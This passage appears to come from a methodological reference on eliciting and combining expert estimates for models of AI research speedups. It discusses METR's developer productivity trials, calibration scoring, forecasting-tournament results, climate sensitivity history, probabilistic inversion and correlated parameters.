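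If everyone answers both versions, the first answer can influence the second. A survey can avoid this by giving each person one version at random, as AI Impacts did with years and probabilities, but that takes a lot of people. Suppose experts' estimates of a speedup typically differ by a factor of 2. With 20 people answering each version, chance alone could easily make one version's average up to about 1.6 times the other's. With five people per version, it could be up to about 2.4 times. Splitting a panel of ten could therefore reveal only a huge framing effect, so its members should answer both versions in random order.

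Researchers disagree about what to publish when the versions give different results. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the AI Impacts survey and found that seven reported at least one of its two main dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. He argues that publishing separate results makes it easier for readers to pick the one they like, and that a single figure will spread regardless of what the researchers do. He would pool the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so heavily on wording, but points out that AI Impacts already pools answers given as years with answers given as probabilities.

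Pooling answers to differently worded questions makes sense if each wording adds its own error to a shared underlying opinion. It makes much less sense if people understood the versions differently. Suppose half a panel takes "speedup" to mean coding and answers 4, while the other half takes it to mean the whole job and answers 1.6. The average of 2.8 matches neither group's estimate, and adding respondents would only make the wrong number look more precise. The modeller has to ask people what they meant.

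If the gap remains after that, researchers can run the model once with each version. For example, METR's lowest and highest medians for value are 1.4 and 2. If these are treated as serial labour speedups at an AI company, Greenblatt's conversion with a labour exponent of 0.55 makes overall progress 1.14 or 1.31 times as fast as without AI, so the choice of wording more than doubles the estimated gain. Using the median for speed by mistake would give 1.55.

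## Checking experts' estimates against measurements

An expert who gives the same answer in every unit can still be wrong, and only a measurement can show this. Researchers have measured very few of the parameters in AI models. The best-known attempt measured the present speedup from AI and found a slowdown, although almost everyone who estimated the effect beforehand had expected a speedup.

### A trial of AI coding tools

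*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. On average, the developers had contributed to their open-source projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

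METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. It gave them detailed information about the study and paid them more for more accurate predictions.

| Who made the estimate | Change in time per task | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 1.25 |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64 |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61 |
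| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

The confidence interval for the measured result ran from 2% to 39% more time. The trial therefore only just rules out that AI made no difference, but easily rules out a 20% time saving. After weeks of using the tools, the developers still overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they used AI, and 0.59 when they did not. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is what a modeller asks for when asking about uplift. They could never observe that difference directly because they did each task only once.

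Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Some said working with AI took less effort. That may have made the work seem faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were giving up speed to make the work easier.

The trial gives good reason to distrust people's estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI. It provides very little evidence about how much later systems help, because these developers knew their projects unusually well, accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and used tools that are now far out of date. Becker and colleagues thought better systems might soon speed up this kind of work.

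The trial does not supply a correction factor either. Dividing the medians of 1.4 to 2 from METR's 2026 survey by 1.5 would give roughly 0.9 to 1.3, but the survey asked about value and the trial measured time. The size of the error may also depend on the size of the effect. Someone who finishes a 20-hour task in two hours is unlikely to be wrong about whether AI helped. METR knows of no other study that has compared self-estimates with an experiment on the same people, so nobody can say how the error has changed as AI has improved.

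### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones (METR, 2026). These are the speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 that Kokotajlo had to weigh against the Anthropic survey. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect, and METR believes both estimates are probably too low.

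Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

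Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and the other seven to nine hours each. All ten tasks take 66 hours with AI instead of 100, a speedup of 1.5. If she keeps the three tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial, the trial compares 63 hours with 70 and measures a speedup of only 1.1. She will hold back more tasks as AI improves.

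Timing the work had also become harder, because developers who ran several AI agents at once often did something else while they waited and could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "very weak evidence" about how much more. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers do not choose, and trials that randomly assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would prevent people from holding back particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join. Anyone who tried to run the experiment with two copies of a laboratory on real teams would also have trouble recruiting, because some people would have to work in copy B.

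### Transcripts and public records

Experiments without AI were becoming expensive, so METR looked for evidence that did not require them. For the transcript study mentioned earlier, METR collected 5,305 records of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts of the work by hand. METR estimated the time staff actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the first estimate by the second gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times.

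There are several reasons to treat these numbers as a soft upper bound. When METR compared the language model's estimates with 34 human ones, the model's were usually within a factor of two or three but tended to be longer. The sessions cover only the work that people chose to give to AI. They also include Cadillac tasks, which made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of one person's code changes. The person with the highest savings ran more than two agents at once on average, and METR could not tell whether the extra output was worth much.

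METR also asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made their work that day. All their answers were below the figures from the transcripts, mostly by a wide margin. In the trial, by contrast, people's estimates were well above the measured result. The transcript figures can't show whether the staff's answers were too low, because those figures also depend on a language model's guess about how long the work would have taken without Claude Code.

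Another approach is to look for the effects of faster research in public. If AI has made researchers several times as productive, then discoveries of some kind should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, collected dozens of records to see whether they were:

| Record | What happened |
|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in all of 2025, 39 by early August 2026 |
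| Security flaws reported in cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 in all of 2025, 36 by late June 2026 |
| New combinatorics papers posted per month | 377 in January 2026, 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no acceleration |
| Time to train a small language model to a set standard | Five improvements credited to AI, no clear acceleration |

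METR concluded that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and that progress in mathematics had accelerated somewhat. It found no clear change in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, the kind of progress that models of AI research mostly describe.

An expert who believes that AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic research should give this some weight, but not much, because AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret and they spend far more on their own algorithms than anybody spends on chess programs. Counts of discoveries, on the other hand, can overstate progress. One firm that tracks security flaws found that the number reported rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. Part of the difference may be delay, since attacks can come long after a flaw is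 reported, but many of the newly found flaws may also matter less.

According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of AI capability show strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models trained to reason step by step. This is consistent with METR's note, because a new training method or more computing power can speed up progress in capabilities without AI contributing more to the research.

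### Questions with known answers

When nobody can measure a parameter, a modeller can instead test the expert with calibration questions, whose answers the modeller knows or will soon learn but the expert doesn't know. A modeller in an AI company could ask how much a team's output fell when it lost some of its chips last spring, then check the records. Unpublished experiments are another good source of questions. Before its results were published, METR's trial would have provided an excellent calibration question for anyone about to estimate a speedup.

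Cooke's classical model, mentioned earlier, turns the answers into weights. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Let p₁ to p₄ be these expected shares, s₁ to s₄ the shares that actually occur, and N the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least

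2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

In words, the score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With ten questions, and with errors spread evenly above and below, the scores are:

| True values outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

An expert's weight is this calibration score multiplied by a second score, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Calibration usually matters much more than narrowness, since it can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds. If two experts give equally narrow ranges, one with two misses gets about eight times the weight of one with four.

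Analysts have to test the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. They seldom learn the true values of the quantities they care about, so they set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen did this in 2008, leaving out one question at a time, and found no significant advantage over giving every expert the same weight. Cooke objected that the test was unfair, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it badly wrong, and the weights are then tested on that same question.

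Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger check in 2017, using 33 studies and setting the weights with 80% of the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combines calibration with narrowness. They did so by producing narrower ranges, even though the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated. Accepting worse calibration for narrower ranges may make sense for a quantity like next year's spending on chips. But a modeller might reasonably prefer equal weights for a capability ceiling, where the main danger is a range that is too narrow.

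This evidence suggests that people who estimate some measurable quantities in their field well tend to estimate others well, but it can't show that they would also do well on a speedup in a hypothetical laboratory. The developers in METR's study would probably have done well on ten calibration questions about how long tasks take, yet their estimates of AI's effect were wrong. Calibration questions therefore need to resemble the parameter as closely as possible. For a speedup, they should be about differences between two conditions.

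### Model inputs from 2022 that now have answers

Some inputs to models of AI progress are measurable quantities, so an analyst can score experts' estimates of them after a few years. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated three of these inputs, and Hadshar later used their estimates in the Direct Approach and biological anchors comparisons.

The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of computing, and the median expert expected $60 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training GPT-4 had cost OpenAI $40 million. OpenAI had probably spent most of that before the tournament ended in October 2022, although no forecaster could have known the amount. The superforecasters' figure was therefore probably already too low when they gave it.

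The $40 million covers energy and the value that the hardware lost during training. Cottier and colleagues found that pricing training runs at cloud rental rates gives costs about twice as high on average, and that buying GPT-4's hardware outright would have cost $800 million. A forecaster using one definition of cost could look very wrong under another, so a calibration question about cost has to include the definition.

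The forecasts of growth were too low under any sensible definition, however. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the largest models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Continuing that trend from GPT-4's release gives about $190 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. At the superforecasters' doubling time of 8.4 years, spending would have risen from $35 million to $490 million in about 2056. Even at the fastest growth in the experts' 90% range, it would have taken until 2036. Epoch's own default range of 34% to 91% a year was also too low, though by less, since a 2.4-fold rise is growth of 140%.

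Some teams gave reasons for their forecasts, pointing out that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years and that big technology companies were cutting their budgets. But a few errors were easy to avoid. Hadshar found that some people forecasting chip prices had used old data and so had unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did. By 2023 the real price was outside the superforecasters' 90% range. A page of current figures, of the kind O'Hagan gives his experts, would have prevented that mistake.

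The forecasts of algorithmic efficiency are harder to judge. Superforecasters expected the computing needed for a given result on ImageNet to halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030. Epoch's estimate from past data, which came out just after the tournament, was a halving every nine months. Over six years, the first rate gives a 13-fold gain and the second a 256-fold gain. But Epoch's figure describes the years before the forecast, and progress on image classification may have slowed since researchers turned to language models. The forecasts are also hard to score because the public table that forecasters relied on had last been updated in May 2019. If nobody adds new results, the table will understate progress.

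Spending, chip prices and efficiency multiply to give effective compute. The forecasts of at least spending and chip prices were wrong in the same direction, so their errors compound.

For an input with a long record, one remedy is to show the expert the extrapolated trend and ask what would make the future different. On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended past trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot but still did not clearly beat the rule. Adding a fixed allowance for surprisingly fast progress would be a mistake, because the same forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

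### Whether accurate forecasters hold different long-run views

The tournament also roughly tests whether a good short-term record helps settle long-term disagreements. AI systems' results on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad surprised nearly everyone, especially superforecasters, who had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from AI specialists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023.

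According to that 2026 review, the superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and they still did in the second year, by which time the machine learning researchers had improved.

People with better forecasting records don't agree about the long run, so a modeller can't simply follow them. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the main risks to humanity by 2100. Choosing the accurate forecasters would therefore have left the disagreement about as wide as before. Short-term accuracy might still predict long-term accuracy, but nobody can score the long-term estimates yet.

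A modeller can run the same check on a parameter. If the experts who did best on the calibration questions give much the same range of speedups as the others, weighting them more heavily will hardly change the result. The modeller then doesn't yet need to settle whether skill on those questions carries over to estimating speedups.

### Four decades of climate sensitivity

Experts have been estimating climate sensitivity, a parameter in climate science, for much longer. It is the amount by which the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C as the most likely value. The panel relied only on a handful of model runs and its own judgment.

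In 1995 M. Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists, each of whom gave a probability distribution for the same quantity. Most of the distributions were wide and overlapped a good deal, but one expert was sure the value was below 1 °C. Morgan and Keith also asked how a large research programme would affect the uncertainty, and several scientists saw a real chance that it would grow.

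The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) raised the lower end of its likely range to 2 °C in 2007, then returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013, so the uncertainty did grow for a while. Its 2021 report gives a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Halving the width of Charney's range took 42 years, and the central value has not changed. The expert who was confident in 1995 now looks clearly wrong.

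This is the most encouraging case for asking experts about something they can't observe, but it has two weaknesses as a test. The 2021 range is itself a judgment by experts, though a far better informed one. Later scientists also all knew Charney's range, and agreement over time is weaker evidence if each panel started from the previous panel's answer. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that the range had become an anchor, which people kept partly because a stable number was useful.

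Climate scientists could also check their estimates in ways that AI modellers cannot. They could study clouds and water vapour directly, compare the warming since the nineteenth century with the rise in carbon dioxide, and reconstruct how the planet responded to large changes in the distant past. These methods depend on different data and point to similar values. AI modellers have no past example of a fully automated laboratory to study. Climate sensitivity also changes slowly, if at all, while the speedup from AI may have changed by the time a survey is published.

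The climate record does support giving wide ranges. Charney's panel acknowledged that it knew little, and its wide range has lasted, while the narrow estimate failed.

### Whom to ask

The people who do the work know the most about it, so they are the natural people to ask about how they spend their time or what happened when chips ran short. But the trial gives little reason to trust their estimates of how much AI helps, and even less reason to ask outside specialists instead, since their predictions were less accurate than the developers'.

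METR recommends that AI companies ask managers, or researchers who study productivity, how much AI has increased the value of employees' work. It argues that these people are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI tools is worthwhile, so their answers might be better grounded and less biased. For example, a manager who has had to choose between a larger AI budget and two more engineers has at least thought about how the value of AI compares with that of extra staff.

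METR expects this, but nobody has tested it. Managers see how much a team produces, but output also rises when the team gets more chips or better staff. A manager who argued for the spending also has a reason to think it worked. Productivity researchers know about findings like METR's and might overreact to them, as METR's staff may have done in its survey.

Forecasters are a better choice for inputs that have a public record and a set date for checking the answer, as long as they start with current data. They have no special access to information from inside AI companies, and superforecasters in particular have been slow to accept how fast AI is improving.

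A company could compare these groups at modest cost. METR suggests surveying the same people repeatedly to see whether the gain they predict for next year matches the gain they report a year later, but this tests only whether their beliefs are consistent. METR's other suggestion is more useful for comparing the groups. It would ask people how much they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then actually take it away from some of them. The company could choose those people at random and record what their teams produce. If it first asked the engineers, their managers and its productivity researchers to predict the result, it could give more weight in the next survey to whichever group came closest.

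## Turning answers into inputs for a model

Even experts who did well on calibration questions rarely give answers that can go straight into a model. An expert can say how much her team would have got done with half its chips, but the modeller needs a probability distribution for an exponent. Experts also give different answers, and how the modeller combines them can move a forecast by years.

### Working back from an observable quantity

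*Experiences in Elicitation* (Kadane and Wolfson, 1998) distinguishes structural elicitation, which asks about a parameter directly, from predictive elicitation. In predictive elicitation, the expert gives a distribution for something observable, and the analyst finds the parameter distribution that would produce it. *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions* (Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan, 2005) divides the work into four stages. The analyst prepares the questions, asks for summaries such as quantiles, fits a distribution to them, and checks whether it represents what the expert thinks. If it doesn't, the analyst asks more questions.

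Take the question about halved compute. Suppose the expert's median is that her team would have made 75% of its actual progress, with a 5% value of 60% and a 95% value of 90%. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, each figure converts to an exponent:

| | Progress with half the compute | Exponent on compute | Exponent on labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% value | 60% | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Median | 75% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
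| 95% value | 90% | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The more of its pace a team would keep after losing half its chips, the less compute matters, so her lowest figure for progress gives the highest exponent on compute. A 5% chance that the team would have kept less than 60% of its pace means a 5% chance that this exponent is above 0.74. If AI gives researchers a labour speedup of 4, her range implies that research goes between 1.4 and 3.2 times as fast, with a median of 2.25.

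### An answer that does not fit

If the analyst asks only one question to estimate one unknown exponent, the expert's answer can't be checked for consistency against another. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) recommend in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that analysts ask for more answers than they strictly need. Any single answer is imprecise, and a distribution fitted to several will probably represent the expert's knowledge better.

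Suppose the analyst also asks how much progress the team would have made with all its chips but half its staff, and the expert answers 70%, 80% and 90%. The formula assumes that halving both inputs halves output, so her two medians should multiply to 50%, but they multiply to 60%. To be consistent with her answer about compute, her median for staff would have to be 67%.

The analyst can go back to the expert and ask, "Your answers suggest that with half the staff and half the chips, your team would still have made 60% of its progress. Do you think that's right?" She may say no and change a number, or she may explain that she had assumed the less productive half of the team would leave, which wasn't part of the question.

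In *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke and Goossens (1999) say that an expert's range should allow for conditions the question leaves unspecified. In their example, an expert is told that clouds cover five eighths of the sky, and she objects that high and low clouds have very different effects. The analyst replies that the height of the clouds is unknown and that her range should allow for both. Here, the analyst could specify that people leave at random, or ask the expert to allow for not knowing who leaves.

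If she stands by the 60%, the model may be wrong. Changing the elasticity of substitution won't make it fit her answers, because her medians add up to 155%, and the two percentages can add up to at most 150% in any CES function of the kind shown at the start of this reference.

The mismatch more likely comes from how the formula measures labour. It treats half the staff as equivalent to the whole staff working at half speed. But if quadrupling a staff is only as good as doubling its speed, as in an earlier example, losing half the staff is like slowing everyone to 71% of their normal speed. With her labour exponent of 0.58, the model would predict 82% of the team's progress, close to her 80%. Since an extra assumption can often be chosen to make two answers agree, the analyst should test this one by asking her another question, such as how much progress the team would make with four times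 the staff and the same chips. The revised model predicts 1.5 times as much.

The analyst could instead keep the model and both answers, and give most weight to exponents whose predictions are reasonably close to both. The best compromise is a labour exponent of about 0.45, which gives 68% for half the compute and 73% for half the staff. Both are about 7 percentage points below what she said. Errors in the same direction suggest a fault in the model, since carelessness would be about as likely to produce errors in opposite directions. With a labour speedup of 4, research would go 1.9 times as fast under the compromise and 2.25 times as fast under the revised model.

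### Reweighting a sample of parameter values

When a model has several parameters, the analyst usually can't solve for them with a logarithm. Probabilistic inversion replaces the algebra with sampling. Du, Kurowicka and Cooke, in *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion*, describe a version that never has to run the model backwards:

1. Draw many sets of parameter values from a deliberately wide starting distribution.
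2. Run the model on each set to compute the quantities that the expert judged.
3. Sort the sets by where those quantities fall among the expert's quantiles.
4. Adjust the weight of each set until the intervals between her 5%, 50% and 95% values contain the right shares of the total weight, which are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

The weighted sets are the parameter distribution. For the answer about halved compute, an analyst could start with 1,000 exponents spread evenly between 0 and 1:

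| Progress with half the compute | Number of samples | Expert's probability | Weight of each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 263 | 5% | 0.19 |
| 60% to 75% | 322 | 45% | 1.40 |
| 75% to 90% | 263 | 45% | 1.71 |
| Above 90% | 152 | 5% | 0.33 |

In this simple case, the method only reproduces the exponents calculated above. With more than one question, correcting the weights for one answer disturbs the fit to the others, so the computer goes through the questions repeatedly until the weights settle.

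Reweighting can't add information that the expert did not supply. For example, the CES functions fitted earlier to an answer of 75%, with ρ at 0, −0.5 and −2, all match her median exactly, so her answer gives the analyst no reason to prefer one. But with unlimited labour, research could go at most 2 times as fast if ρ is −2 and at most 7.2 times as fast if ρ is −0.5, while there is no limit if ρ is 0. A modeller who reports a distribution for that limit is mostly reporting the starting distribution, however many samples the computer drew.

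Tools for this work are improving slowly. Mikkola and colleagues found in 2021 that most methods handled only one kind of model, that few people used them, and that there was no prominent success that might persuade others to try. More recent software, such as the Python package described in *elicito* (2025), uses simulation to fit distributions to expert answers about either parameters or observable quantities.

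### Plumes and root crops

The largest early use of probabilistic inversion was in nuclear safety. In the 1990s the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied the uncertainty in two computer models of the consequences of a nuclear accident. The developers of earlier versions had chosen most of the probability distributions themselves, as AI modellers often do now. *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) describes how the two bodies instead recruited 68 experts in eight panels, and each panel answered between 77 and 505 questions. Every question was about something that an experiment could in principle measure, so the experts did not need to believe the models or even know them.

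One formula gave the width of a radioactive plume as A × x^B, where x is the distance downwind. Nobody can measure A or B directly, and even the units of A depend on the value of B, so eight experts estimated the plume's width at five distances instead. In a simplified version with two of these distances, Du and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of A and B. At first, 45% of the pairs gave a plume wider than the panel's 95% value at both distances. After reweighting, such pairs had under 5% of the total weight.

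*Processing Expert Judgements in Accident Consequence Modelling* (Cooke and Kraan, 2000) describes another panel, on root crops. The model needed transfer coefficients, the rates at which radioactive material moves between the soil and the different parts of a plant. The experts instead judged the concentration of caesium and strontium in the edible part at harvest if the material had landed on the plant 15, 30, 60 or 90 days earlier. The analysts then worked back from these judgements to the coefficients. They did this for 33 models in all.

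The fit was not always good. The fitted distribution reproduced all three of the panel's quantiles for caesium that landed 15 days before harvest, but for caesium that landed 90 days before harvest, its median was less than a quarter of the panel's.

### When no distribution fits

Sometimes no set of weights can match all of an expert's answers, as with the two answers about halved inputs. Her answer about compute implies a 50% chance that the team would keep more than 75% of its pace with half the chips. Under the original formula, her answer about staff implies only a 5% chance that it would keep more than 71% with half the chips, so no distribution for the exponent can match both answers.

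Du and colleagues say that this is typical in practice. Their example is a model of how bacteria spread along a chicken processing line. Drawing more samples did not solve the problem, and they concluded that the experts' answers were not really compatible with the model.

The reweighting procedure then determines how the errors are spread across the questions. Iterative proportional fitting corrects the weights for one question at a time. If no weights fit every answer exactly, it never converges, and when it is stopped, the weights fit the last question corrected exactly but may fit others badly. PARFUM computes a separate correction for each question and averages them, which spreads the errors more evenly. Du and colleagues prefer PARFUM when the answers conflict.

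The analyst can't tell from either procedure whether the expert or the model is wrong. The analyst should first check that the starting distribution was wide enough, because reweighting can't give probability to values that were never sampled. If it was, the analyst can, as with a single pair of answers, return to the expert, change the model, or accept a compromise and publish how far it is from each answer.

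### Parameters that go together

In the plume example, A and B were strongly negatively correlated. The panel's median plume width at one kilometre was 172 metres, which could come from an A of 1.37 and a B of 0.7, or an A of 0.17 and a B of 1. An analyst who sampled each parameter independently from its range would sometimes combine an A of 1.37 with a B of 1, giving a plume 1,370 metres wide, about four times the panel's 95% value.

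The same thing can happen in a model of AI research. Suppose an expert is confident that AI now makes algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast, but she is unsure why. She thinks either the labour speedup is 2 and the labour exponent is 0.58, or the labour speedup is 4 and the exponent is 0.29. Sampling the two parameters independently gives 1.5 in only half the runs. In the other half, research goes 1.2 or 2.25 times as fast, which she doesn't believe.

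Macroeconomists have run into this problem with models of the whole economy. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2008), in *Forming Priors for DSGE Models*, object that economists usually treat all the parameters as independent, which gives real weight to combinations for which the model is "quite unreasonable". In their simple example, a quantity such as growth equals θ₁ times its previous value, plus θ₂, plus a random shock. Its long-run average is θ₂ / (1 − θ₁). If θ₂ is 1, the average is 2 when θ₁ is 0.5 but 20 when θ₁ is 0.95. An economist who is fairly sure of the average should start with a distribution for it, then derive θ₂ from the average and θ₁.

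Their full method similarly derives the joint distribution of the parameters that describe economic shocks from beliefs about observable features of the economy, such as how much inflation varies. They still treat some other parameters as independent, including those whose evidence comes from unrelated studies. This seems a sensible default for AI models too.

When parameters are likely to be related, an analyst can ask about the relationship directly, though even trained statisticians find it hard to estimate a correlation coefficient. The nuclear study used an easier question, which for a model of AI might read:

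> Suppose the labour speedup turned out to be higher than your median. What is the probability that the labour exponent would also be higher than your median?

An answer of 50% means the two are unrelated. If both have normal distributions, 75% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 and 10% to about −0.95. The expert who is confident of the 1.5 should give a low figure. Cooke and Goossens report that their experts soon became comfortable with this kind of question.

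Some relationships depend on a yes-or-no condition. For example, extra labour may help much less if experiments need more compute as the largest training runs grow. The analyst can then ask for the probability that experiments will need more compute, one distribution for the effect of extra labour if they do, and another if they don't.

Cooke and Kraan measured how much these relationships affected the results for root crops. They compared the model's 95% value with its 5% value, with and without the correlations between parameters. These are the ratios for strontium:

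| Time from deposit to harvest | With correlations | Without correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 30 days | 1,290 | 1,360 |
| 60 days | 400 | 1,380 |
| 90 days | 220 | 1,700 |

Ignoring the correlations made the range far too wide at 90 days and too narrow at 15, so a modeller can't assume that independence is the cautious choice.

A model with 33 parameters has 528 pairwise correlations, far too many to ask experts about. Cooke and Goossens suggest looking for pairs of questions whose answers depend on the same unstated fact. For instance, two questions about future speedups might both depend on whether somebody finds a better training method. Another solution is to ask experts about the combined result, such as the present pace of research, and use probabilistic inversion to find the correlation.

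### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose two experts estimate how many times faster AI progress would go in a fully automated laboratory. One says 1.5 and the other says 20, as two of Forethought's interviewees did. The modeller wants to know how long the laboratory would take to make ten years' worth of progress at the normal pace:

| Method | Multiplier | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use only one expert's answer | 1.5 | 6.7 |
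| Use only the other's | 20 | 0.5 |
| Average the multipliers, then run the model | 10.75 | 0.9 |
| Run the model for each expert, then average the results | – | 3.6 |

With an arithmetic mean of the multipliers, the cautious expert's answer has almost no effect on the result. The geometric mean, about 5.5, is less lopsided and gives 1.8 years, but it still describes a laboratory that neither expert expects. The modeller should therefore run each expert's answers through the model separately and combine the outputs.

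Even 3.6 years is a poor summary, because neither expert expects it. If the modeller trusts the two experts equally, the result is a 50% chance of about half a year and a 50% chance of nearly seven years. A government that needs two years to prepare would then know it has an even chance of being ready. It would expect to be ready if it were given only a forecast of 3.6 years, and to be too late if it were given 0.9 years.

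If experts give full distributions, the modeller can choose an expert at random for each run and draw every parameter from that expert's answers. If one expert deserves twice the weight, the modeller can set the program to choose her twice as often. Because each run uses only one expert's answers, it combines optimism about coding with pessimism about compute only if that expert holds both views.

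However, every expert then has to answer every question. Murray and colleagues keep the same group for a whole risk model, partly because estimating one parameter helps with the next. Their models can have tens of parameters, each with estimates for five levels of AI capability, so the experts answer in their own time over a long period. If a modeller asks different specialists about chips and algorithms, no expert gives a complete set of answers. The modeller then has to combine each group's answers before asking how the two subjects are related.

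A modeller who relies on published estimates faces the same problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient, ranging from 9% a year to a factor of 3.2. It averages their growth rates and uses a bell-shaped distribution on a log scale, centred on a factor of about 2.5. This distribution gives practically no chance of growth as slow as 9%, although that estimate has a sixth of the weight. Choosing one of the four estimates for each run, according to their weights, would have produced 9% about a sixth of the time. The 9% estimate covers only improvements that help equally at every scale, so it may not measure the same thing as the others. In that case, the modeller should either leave it out or adjust it before combining the estimates.

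The same paper's list of estimates for the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute includes two very different ones by Whitfill and Wu. The elasticity is −0.10, effectively zero, if compute means what the largest experiments use, and 2.58 if it means all research compute. Extra labour is almost useless without more chips in the first case and can replace chips quite easily in the second. Neither estimate supports using their average, 1.24.

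Combining experts' answers can produce a better result than any one expert's, but it can't make up for a panel that doesn't know the subject. In the nuclear study's panel on plumes, the best of the eight experts had a calibration score of 0.13. The combination scored 0.15 when the experts were weighted equally and 0.90 when they were weighted by performance, though the 0.90 was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. In the panel on soil and plants, each of the four experts scored 0.0001, and so did both combinations.

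Suitable experts on AI risk are scarce because few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is developing, so some researchers have tried asking language models instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that such estimates reflect the models' training and that nobody has shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. Adding several language models to a panel could also mean counting the same training text more than once.

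### Showing experts what their answers imply

Before using an expert's distributions, the modeller should run the model with them and show her the results. Parameter values that each look moderate can have startling consequences when combined. In most simulations of METR's simple timelines model, for example, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000. An expert whose answers led to such figures might decide that one of her parameters was wrong, that the model left out an obstacle, or that she should change her mind about 2035.

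All of these responses are reasonable and make her views more coherent. She can notice a conflict between her parameters and her expectations only if she sees both.

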